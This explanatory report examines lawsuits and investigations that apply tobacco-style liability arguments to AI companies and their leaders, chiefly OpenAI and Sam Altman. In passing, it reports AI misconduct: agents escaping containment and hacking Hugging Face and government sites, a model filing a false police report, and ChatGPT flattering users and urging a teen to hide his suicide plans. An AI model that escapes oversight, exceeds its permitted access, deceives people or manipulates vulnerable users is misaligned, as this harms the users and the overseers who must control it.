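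Two American lawyers, David Arkush and Donald Braman, argue in *Climate Homicide* that prosecutors could charge oil companies over deaths from climate change. Someone who recklessly causes a death can be guilty of manslaughter without intending to kill, and the companies' early research would help prove that they knew the risk. In 2024 Public Citizen, where Arkush directs the climate programme, published a memo applying the argument to a July 2023 heatwave in Arizona in which hundreds of people died.

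Causation would be a serious obstacle. Scientists can estimate how much climate change increased the chance of a heatwave, but a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular company's conduct contributed enough to a particular death. The proposal is mainly about companies, and to convict an executive, a prosecutor would also have to show which of the company's decisions that person made and connect those decisions to the death. No American prosecutor appears to have brought such a case.

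### Why the Sacklers paid

The Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, and several members sat on its board. In 2020 they agreed to pay the federal government $225 million to settle civil claims. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a settlement that requires the family to pay between $6.5 billion and $7 billion over 15 years to states, local governments, individual victims and others. The Sacklers denied wrongdoing, no court found them liable at trial, and prosecutors have not charged any of them with a crime.

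Three things made the Sackler family easier to pursue than the head of a typical large company. First, they had been closely involved in running Purdue, and state lawyers obtained emails in which Richard Sackler, a former president of the company, pressed for higher sales. Second, the family had taken more than $10 billion out of the company from 2008 onwards, although about half of that went to taxes and investments. Third, when Purdue went bankrupt in 2019, its creditors could argue that the family had moved money out of their reach, and they had little hope of being repaid in full unless the family contributed.

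A public company's chief executive may be rich, but usually hasn't taken out the money the company would need to pay plaintiffs. If the company can pay, plaintiffs have less reason to spend years pursuing the executive. Companies also commonly insure their executives and cover their legal costs, so an executive who settles may personally pay little.

The Sacklers nearly got legal protection like that given to tobacco executives in 1998. An earlier version of the bankruptcy settlement would have shielded them from future opioid lawsuits, including those brought by people who had not agreed to it. The Supreme Court rejected that version in June 2024. The family then offered more money, and people who don't accept the new settlement can still sue them.

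### What a claimant has to prove

A person who sues an executive for hiding a danger generally needs evidence of the following:

1. **A specific deception.** The claimant has to identify what the executive said, when and to whom, or which fact was missing and where it should have appeared. A general promise to care about safety is unlikely to be enough.
2. **The executive's own part in it.** The executive must have made or approved the statement, or directed other people to conceal the danger. Meeting minutes, edited drafts and testimony from subordinates can help to prove this.
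3. **Knowledge at the time.** In some cases it is enough that the executive recklessly disregarded the truth.
4. **A duty to speak, if the executive stayed silent.** This usually comes from a contract or another close relationship with the claimant. A claimant who can prove that the executive took part in the company's concealment may be able to rely on the company's duty instead.
5. **Reliance.** The claimant must have seen or heard the false statement, or been likely to see the missing warning, and must show that the truth would have changed what he or she did. A state suing under a consumer protection law can often skip this step.
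6. **Harm from the hidden danger.** A lie about some other risk doesn't count.

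## How are these tactics being used against AI companies and their leaders?

State attorneys general, bereaved families, campaign groups and federal regulators are using tactics from the tobacco cases against AI companies, especially OpenAI. These efforts have made embarrassing evidence public, but no American court appears to have ruled that the head of an AI company is personally liable for harm its product caused. Most of the cases are less than a year old.

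### From cigarettes to Instagram

Lawyers suing AI companies have borrowed a lot from recent cases against social media companies. Unlike smokers' cases, those cases had to deal with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. A parent who blamed Instagram for showing her daughter other people's posts about dieting would therefore probably lose. Lawyers argued instead that the companies had designed the apps badly, with features such as endless scrolling and autoplay that kept children using them.

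Two juries accepted versions of this case in March 2026. In Santa Fe, a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law, partly by misleading people about how safe its apps were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a lawsuit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child, and awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages. Mark Zuckerberg testified in the Los Angeles trial but was not a defendant.

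The states posed a much greater threat to Meta. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against the company that began in 2023. Meta settled in August 2026. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts the settlement at $18 billion, about 30% of Meta's roughly $60 billion profit in 2025.

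A plaintiff who sues over a product's design doesn't need much of the concealment model. She has to show that the product was unreasonably dangerous and harmed her, but not that anyone lied or that she believed the lie. This approach may work even better against chatbots, because ChatGPT writes its own answers and OpenAI can't easily blame them on another user, but courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects chatbots. Design claims are also less suited to campaigns against individuals, because a flawed design is usually the work of many people.

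### Florida's ten claims

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, combining the design argument with the older accusation of deception. The Attorney General made ten claims, the first four under the state's deceptive-practices law.

| Claim | What the state says the defendants did |
|---|---|
| 1. Unfair practices | Offered children a dangerous product without checking their ages or testing it adequately |
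| 2. Unconscionable practices | Gave consumers take-it-or-leave-it terms for a product they had no reasonable chance to understand |
| 3. Deceptive practices | Described ChatGPT as safe, capable and properly tested, and made it talk like a person |
| 4. Unfair use of children's data | Collected personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |
| 5. Negligence | Took too little care over design, testing and warnings |
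| 6. Gross negligence | Recklessly ignored precautions that OpenAI's own scientists had urged |
| 7. Defective design | Released a chatbot that was less safe than ordinary users would expect |
| 8. Failure to warn | Did not tell users that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence |
| 9. Fraudulent misrepresentation (OpenAI only) | Told the public that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe |
| 10. Public nuisance | Endangered public health and safety across Florida |

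The design and warning claims rely on strict liability, under which a company that makes or sells a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. They are probably the weakest claims against Altman, who runs the business but doesn't personally sell ChatGPT. The state also has to persuade a jury that the chatbot's dangers outweigh its benefits, or that OpenAI could have built a safer one. OpenAI can point to the very large number of people who find ChatGPT useful. The state's best answer is that users could have had nearly all of those benefits from a chatbot that flattered them less and didn't try to prolong conversations.

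Florida is asking for civil penalties, damages and its legal costs. It also wants permanent orders to stop the defendants from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data from children under 13 without telling parents and getting their consent. It has not asked the court to remove Altman or bar him from running a company, a step government lawyers once considered taking against tobacco executives.

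### What Altman is accused of doing

Running OpenAI is not enough to make Altman liable under the personal participation test, so the state's lawyers tried to connect him to specific decisions. They say he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, but they give no examples.

Their strongest allegation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. They say OpenAI learned that Google was about to release a new model, moved its own launch to the day before, and spent one week on safety testing that should have taken months. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them. The state says that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, was using GPT-4o, as were four other people whose cases it describes.

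If this is true, Altman made a specific decision that plausibly left the product more dangerous. But the state's lawyers quote an employee's complaint about the rushed launch, not a document recording what Altman decided. They allege that ChatGPT helped Phoenix Ikner prepare for the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died, but they don't say which model he was using. They will also have to show that more testing would have found the problem and led OpenAI to fix it.

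Two other allegations concern what Altman told colleagues about safety reviews. In December 2022 he assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4. The board asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of them. In 2023 he said OpenAI's lawyers had advised that a model did not need a safety review. The company's general counsel wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

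Florida is suing on behalf of consumers, who never heard either statement. The incidents would be stronger examples of concealment if the board were suing, but they may still help show that Altman knew about the safety reviews and was willing to go without them.

The state's lawyers also describe at length Altman's alleged dishonesty at two earlier companies, Loopt and Y Combinator. A jury might never hear much of this, because courts don't usually let a plaintiff prove that someone lied by showing that he lied before. Altman's public statements are more relevant but often vague. For example, he promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which his lawyers can call ordinary sales talk, much as Zuckerberg's lawyers did with his remarks about safety.

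Florida prosecutors are conducting a separate criminal investigation. They opened it after reading Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

### A request to stop new models

OpenAI first tried to move Florida's civil suit to federal court, as oil companies had done with the climate cases. It argued that the suit raised a federal question because the state had cited a federal law on children's privacy, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The state's lawyers had expected this and had written in the complaint that they cited federal statutes only to show what counted as unfair under Florida law.

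A federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The detour through federal court took about three months, compared with five years in Boulder's climate suit.

On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state's lawyers argued that the defendants had themselves called for such limits.

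Much of Florida's evidence was new. The state cited incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human help. Some had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and others had tried to hack US government websites. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the state also cited tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. Investigators know of no real-world harm from most of the incidents they have examined.

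Uthmeier was now asking for much more than he had in June, when the state's lawyers wrote mainly about children, violence and bad advice. One of OpenAI's agents broke into a website in Australia, but that did not deceive anyone in Florida, so the state has to explain why a local court should control how a California company trains its models. ExxonMobil raises a similar objection to Boulder's lawsuit.

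OpenAI had also recently announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards, so it could argue that a court order was unnecessary. The state could reply that OpenAI can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company would work with states on policies covering the whole industry and "not just one company".

### Eight more states

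Other states had been investigating OpenAI since at least June, when a coalition of attorneys general asked it for information on many topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states behind the eight suits shared lawyers and that their complaints contained large identical passages. Like Florida, all eight accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was harmful, and of designing it to make users dependent by flattering them and imitating human emotion.

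The other states' suits differ from Florida's, and from one another, in some details. Press reports describe them as suits against OpenAI, whereas Florida also sued Altman. Montana brought a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa brought one over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the states want to restrict the development of AI models that improve themselves unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for such alignment, so an order in those terms might effectively ban the development of these models.

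OpenAI now has to defend similar claims in nine states, and winning in one would not end the cases in the others. The tobacco companies faced the same problem in the 1990s, and it was one reason they settled. Their settlement was so large partly because nearly every state joined it. But the nine attorneys general in the OpenAI cases are far fewer than the 42 who sued Meta, and all but Arizona's are Republicans.

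OpenAI responded to the October suits by listing its precautions, including parental controls, reminders to take a break and protections for younger users. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards. It said that "no system can be perfect". Unlike the cigarette makers in 1954, OpenAI accepts that its product can go wrong but argues that it has taken reasonable care, a claim a jury can decide without finding that anyone lied.

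### Families and founders

Private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, and its partners had already filed about a dozen suits in California when they filed four more on 14 October. California's courts have combined many of the earlier suits into a single proceeding. On 13 October, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

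Some families have sued Altman by name, including Adam Raine's parents in August 2025 and the mother of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax.

In the Raine case, OpenAI responded that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Cigarette companies successfully defended themselves for forty years by blaming their customers, but that defence is likely to be less persuasive when the customer was 16. Florida's lawyers also quote messages in which ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his family see what he was planning.

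OpenAI used a different defence when it asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting. It argued that it could not have known what its user Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow of one victim has also had to argue that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

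Florida's lawyers quote a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI said GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes. The report is good evidence that OpenAI foresaw the general kind of harm, but not that it could have identified Ikner. It is also poor evidence of concealment, because OpenAI published it.

A case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, came closer to testing whether founders are personally liable. Megan Garcia sued the company and its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge allowed product liability claims to proceed. The founders argued that they had no connection to Florida and that the court had no reason to disregard the legal separation between them and the company, according to *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). The parties agreed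 to settle in January 2026, before a trial decided whether the founders were liable.

Altman lives in California and could make the same argument in Florida. The state's lawyers tried to preempt it by alleging that he directed and approved conduct that harmed Floridians. No court appears to have ruled on his liability in that case or in any of the family cases.

### Suing over a disaster that hasn't happened

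Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued five AI developers in a San Francisco court on 12 November 2026. The defendants are companies in the Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX groups. The nonprofits want a court order, not damages. They did not sue any executives, but they quote several executives' warnings as evidence.

Both choices make sense because the nonprofits sued under California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under that law, a private plaintiff can ask a judge to stop the practice or order the return of money, but can't collect damages. A court order against a company also generally binds the officers who run it, so the nonprofits would have gained little by suing Altman or Dario Amodei as well.

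Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with harm that has already happened. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice. The complaint also cites a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. It argues that these systems are already breaking the law, and that the same lack of control could lead to far worse cyberattacks or to biological weapons.

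Judges are usually reluctant to act on a danger that may never materialize. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a physics experiment near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. But the physicists in charge said the experiment was safe, while several AI company leaders say their technology might not be. California's courts also don't have to follow the federal rule.

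A better precedent for the nonprofits comes from Wilsonville, Illinois, where a company was burying toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine. In 1981, the state's supreme court upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste. The site had not yet injured anyone, but the court thought serious harm was highly probable. One judge went further and wrote that a court should require a lower probability if the harm would be severe. That reasoning would greatly help the nonprofits, but it was one judge's opinion, and experts could examine the ground under Wilsonville much more easily than they can predict what future AI systems will do.

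The nonprofits also have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, California has required private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that staff time an organization diverts to deal with the problem can sometimes count as such a loss. The AI companies will probably argue that some of these groups exist to campaign about AI, so they did not divert staff time by doing so.

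Even if the nonprofits overcome these objections, a judge may not know what to order. The July escape might justify requiring stronger containment and faster reporting, but it is harder to justify a halt in development on that basis. The Dutch order against Shell failed on appeal partly because the judges could not settle on the percentage by which Shell should cut emissions. A California judge would have to decide which AI systems are too advanced and what evidence would show that they are safe enough to keep developing.

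### Brockman's diary

The most revealing disclosures about OpenAI's leaders came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a rival AI company. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026 before Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge who had dismissed the claims against Zuckerberg.

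Brockman had to hand over his private diary. In 2017, while OpenAI was still a nonprofit, he had asked himself what he really wanted and written, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" In another entry, he discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company and wrote that "making the money for us sounds great". Tasha McCauley, a former board member, testified that Altman had fostered a "toxic culture of lying". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had been questioned under oath about memos in which he told the board that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person".

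The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. The jury therefore didn't decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise. But the evidence stayed public, as Minnesota's tobacco documents did, and Florida's lawyers were soon quoting it.

The disclosures are much weaker evidence of concealment than the tobacco papers. They are mostly about money and whether Altman was honest with his colleagues, and Brockman wrote the best-known entries five years before ChatGPT existed. They don't show what OpenAI's leaders knew about the chatbot's effect on teenagers. Musk's lawyers also chose their exhibits to win a dispute over OpenAI's structure, and outsiders can't check whether they are typical.

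### Executives questioned in private

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may come closer to obtaining the missing evidence. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

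FTC lawyers normally question witnesses in private, so the public will see nothing like the 1994 tobacco hearing. The questioning may be more productive, though, because an FTC lawyer can read a company's files first, then show an executive a memo and ask when he saw it and what he did next. The answers may stay confidential unless the agency sues, which is a disadvantage for campaigners.

The inquiry still threatens the companies. Anthropic has said it could bring significant costs and force changes to how its models are designed. The FTC can also pursue executives personally, as it did with Drizly's chief executive.

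| Action | Closest tobacco or oil counterpart | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Social media cases against Meta | The states' tobacco suits and the 1998 settlement | Two verdicts against Meta in March 2026 and an $18 billion settlement in August |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman | Mississippi's 1994 suit, the first by a state | Back in state court since September 2026; no known ruling on Altman's liability |
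| Eight state suits against OpenAI | The states that followed Mississippi | Filed in October 2026 |
| Private suits, some naming Altman | Smokers' suits from 1954 onwards | Dozens filed; many of the California cases combined |
| Nonprofits' suit against five developers | Milieudefensie's suit to make Shell cut emissions | Filed in November 2026 |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Discovery in Minnesota's tobacco case | Musk lost because he sued too late; diary entries and testimony became public |
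| FTC inquiry | Henry Waxman's 1994 investigation in Congress | Subpoenas and demands for testimony; no case announced by the end of October 2026 |

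## Do AI leaders who warn of danger fit the tobacco pattern?

AI leaders who warn of catastrophe don't fit the tobacco pattern well, because they announced the danger themselves, and private emails between OpenAI's founders suggest that they meant it. The pattern fits particular products or practices better, such as how OpenAI tested a chatbot or what it let former employees say. Even in those cases, the evidence that leaders knew of a harm and lied to the public about it is much weaker than it was for tobacco.

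### What the leaders have said

In February 2015, about ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine was more likely to wipe people out while pursuing some other goal than out of malice. In an interview that year, he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

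In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as preventing pandemics and nuclear war should be.

In September 2025 Amodei also put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The following January he published a 38-page essay on the danger of what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called "civilization-level damage". In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. That warning is weaker evidence of what anyone at the company believes, because a company selling shares can be liable for leaving out a risk, so its lawyers tend to list every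 risk they can.

In November 2025, Amodei said on CBS's *60 Minutes* that if AI companies didn't talk about the risks, they could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew of dangers and neither talked about them nor prevented them. Warning about the risks avoids the silence he described, but it doesn't by itself prevent the dangers.

Other AI developers have also issued warnings. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote Elon Musk comparing AI development to "summoning the demon". They also quote a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Even Mark Zuckerberg, who in 2017 called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible, has since written about keeping superintelligence under human control. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that some chief executives now support slowing development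 so that safety measures can catch up.

Some people in the industry dispute these warnings. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has long argued that fears of AI taking over are misplaced. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. All three have had a financial or reputational stake in AI, as the tobacco presidents had in cigarettes. But they would fit the concealment model only if they privately believed the opposite of what they say, and no public memo or testimony suggests that they do.

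### Can a company conceal what its chief executive announces?

The simplest reply to the tobacco comparison is that AI leaders have not denied the danger. Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris denied on television a danger that his head of research had told him about. Altman published his fears before he had a product to sell. This reply seems right about the risk of extinction.

But one honest statement doesn't clear a company, because the company may tell other audiences something different. Exxon's scientists published accurate climate research while the company ran advertisements that cast doubt on it. The Florida Attorney General describes OpenAI advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and social media posts that encourage people to use it to manage their healthcare. The state's lawyers complain that the advertisements don't mention that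 ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI does warn users on ChatGPT's screen that it can make mistakes, but that warning is much milder than what Altman wrote on his blog.

Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared what ExxonMobil acknowledged in its advertisements, research papers and internal documents. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI companies. Until someone does, it is hard to say whether OpenAI's customers have had a fair account of the risks or only its more attentive critics have.

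A company can also admit a danger and carry on regardless. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined ExxonMobil issuing an excellent statement on climate change. The company has listened to the leading environmentalists, calls preventing climate change its core value, and promises to do everything they want once climate change becomes a real threat. It doesn't apologise for the oil it has already pumped or plan to stop pumping. Alexander wrote that he felt the same way about OpenAI's new statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, as he would about Exxon's.

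Alexander found OpenAI more believable than his imaginary oil company. Each additional half degree of warming does damage, but AI might do little harm until it reaches a certain level of ability, so a developer could sensibly sell chatbots now and become careful later. Alexander objected that selling chatbots brings that level closer. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. He suspected they had overreacted but thought they were right to move the date earlier.

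OpenAI argued that releasing systems gradually gives people time to learn from the weaker ones. Alexander answered that this was an argument for waiting after each release until people had adapted, and OpenAI hadn't waited. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February and was expected to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander wanted the company to say in advance exactly what would make it change course, much as ExxonMobil might commit to changing when warming passed 1.5°C.

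The charge against Alexander's oil company is recklessness, since the company isn't hiding anything and so doesn't fit the concealment model. To prove recklessness, a critic has to show what a careful company would have done instead. For AI, this is harder than producing an incriminating memo, because experts disagree about how much care is enough.

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

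Some critics think the warnings are a way of avoiding regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts them with the cigarette makers' 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel. The tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about harms that haven't happened yet, which makes discrimination, deepfakes and other existing problems look small and suggests that only the companies that built such powerful systems can control them.

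Kayser-Bril, of the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, bases his argument mainly on timing. In March 2023 Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, which dealt largely with present harms. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and praised American companies' voluntary rules moments later.

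Kayser-Bril's evidence is suggestive, but he has no document showing that anyone planned a distraction, and he thinks a secret meeting unlikely. The same events would have followed if the executives were frightened and politicians listened to them. The distraction also didn't work very well, since the AI Act that became law in 2024 still covered AI used in hiring, lending and policing. Legislators had also added rules for the most capable general models, partly because of worries about catastrophe. Kayser-Bril has a stronger point when he notes that the Commission later tried to weaken the act.

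Some direct evidence suggests that talk of extinction doesn't crowd out the public's other concerns about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran survey experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about AI destroying humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and job losses. The experiments measured ordinary people's opinions just after reading, so they don't rule out an effect on legislators, who have limited time and hear from lobbyists every week.

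A second cynical theory is that the warnings are advertising. Alexander quoted the writer Brian Chau, who argued that a company can sound both modest and exciting by calling itself dangerous, whereas calling itself exciting would sound boastful. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a letter in which the British politician Darren Jones mentioned claims of "marketing hype" before AI companies sell shares to the public. Jones thought governments should step in whether or not the claims were true.

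When Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers had used its Claude model in a largely automated cyberattack, LeCun accused people of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would ban open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's. Other critics call the company's approach "safety theater" (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). Amodei replied on *60 Minutes* that his concerns are genuine and that people can already check some of what Anthropic reports (CBS News).

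The best evidence that the fears are sincere comes from Musk's lawsuit. In May 2015 Altman wrote privately to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Two years later Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly to prevent a dictatorship based on AGI, and that they were worried about giving Musk too much control. None of them was writing for customers or regulators. Lawyers found private statements in the tobacco companies' files that contradicted the public ones, but what has emerged so far from OpenAI's files is consistent with its leaders' public warnings of catastrophe.

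Many people with less to gain than AI leaders share these fears. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers, and he signed the extinction statement along with hundreds of academics. Most signatories had nothing to sell, which makes it less likely that the statement was a marketing exercise.

Sincere people can still benefit from what they believe, and may believe it more readily for that reason. A leader such as Amodei could also mean every warning he gives and still neglect smaller harms. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She thinks Anthropic's safety policy has always concentrated on future catastrophes and paid too little attention to ordinary chatbot errors, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in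 sector*.

### Warnings as evidence of knowledge

Sincere warnings are more useful to plaintiffs' lawyers than insincere ones because they show what the speaker knew. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, imagine a lawyer reading Altman's and Amodei's warnings to a jury and adding that the companies "unleashed it and sold it to your kid". They call candour "good for safety but terrible for litigation".

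Florida's lawyers devote a section of their complaint to what OpenAI and Altman know about ChatGPT's dangers, and they use the extinction warnings again in their design claim. That claim doesn't depend on what the defendants knew, so the warnings aren't essential to it. But they make the product sound more dangerous when the jury weighs its risks against its benefits, and they help build a case for punitive damages.

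Some of the quotations are less damaging in context. The lawyers write that Altman keeps guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks in case "A.I. attacks us". But in the 2016 *New Yorker* profile where he described these supplies, he had just mentioned engineered viruses and nuclear war as well as AI, and the antibiotics and gas masks would be of little use against AI.

Foreseeability is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs, because a warning about superhuman machines doesn't show that Altman expected ChatGPT to encourage a 16-year-old's suicide. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Altman's warnings could matter much more if Hugging Face sued. When an interviewer asked him in 2023 why people should be nervous about AI, he mentioned systems that could design new pathogens or "hack into computer systems", so he would have trouble arguing that nobody could have expected the break-in.

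Knowledge also affects punitive damages. Under Florida law a plaintiff needs a judge's permission to seek them, and has to offer some evidence first. The plaintiff must then prove, to a higher standard than in the rest of the case, one of two things:

- **Intentional misconduct:** the defendant knew that the conduct was wrong and very likely to injure someone, and did it anyway.
- **Gross negligence:** the defendant was so careless as to show a conscious disregard for other people's lives, safety or rights.

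When an employee is at fault, the company generally owes punitive damages only if its managers took part in the misconduct, knowingly consented to it or were grossly negligent themselves. OpenAI could therefore owe punitive damages because of what Altman knew, even if a court dismissed the claims against him personally.

The nonprofits that sued five developers in November 2026 use the warnings differently. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports their allegation that the companies knowingly created a catastrophic risk. But because they want a court to order a stop to development, showing that the risk is real matters more to them than showing that anyone behaved badly. After listing the executives' predictions, their lawyers write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Courts generally let a plaintiff use an opponent's own statements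 as evidence, and the companies' lawyers may find it awkward to argue that their chief executives were exaggerating.

Still, a chief executive's guess isn't a measurement, and Amodei's 25% is not the number a court would need. American judges often describe negligence with a rule from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, in which Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. In simplified form, a company is negligent if

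*B* < Δ*P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, Δ*P* is how much it reduces the probability of the harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. The total risk doesn't appear in the formula. If a particular test would make no difference to the outcome, skipping it isn't negligent even when the danger is enormous.

For extinction, though, *L* is so large that the formula is little use as a guide. Government agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of 340 million Americans would count as a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. A precaution that lowered the probability by one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion. Almost any safety measure would then be compulsory if someone could show it had even a tiny effect. Judges will probably be reluctant to decide cases this way and will want evidence of a specific failure and a specific harm.

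The companies' obvious defence, which VandeHei and Allen also describe, is that they warned people often and worked hard to protect them. Precautions are a good answer to a charge of conscious disregard, but warnings are one only if they cover the relevant danger and reach the people who need them. After 1966 cigarette makers could point to a label on every pack, which smokers could hardly claim not to have seen. A parent whose teenager uses ChatGPT for homework has probably never read Altman's blog, and would learn nothing about self-harm from it.

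### What OpenAI was less open about

Florida's lawyers can accuse Altman both of knowing the dangers and of failing to warn about them because the two accusations concern different dangers. Leaders may speak freely about a distant catastrophe, since it embarrasses no one in particular, and say much less about a rushed safety test or a chatbot that flatters its users. This is the most serious version of the tobacco comparison, and most of the evidence for it concerns OpenAI.

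The clearest evidence is a set of secrecy agreements that the journalist Kelsey Piper described in Vox in May 2024. She reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign them, promising never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares had made up most of his family's wealth.

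Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company papers from April 2023 that bore his signature and gave the company the power to carry out the threat. A chief executive may sign papers he hasn't read, so this doesn't prove he was lying. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the agreements.

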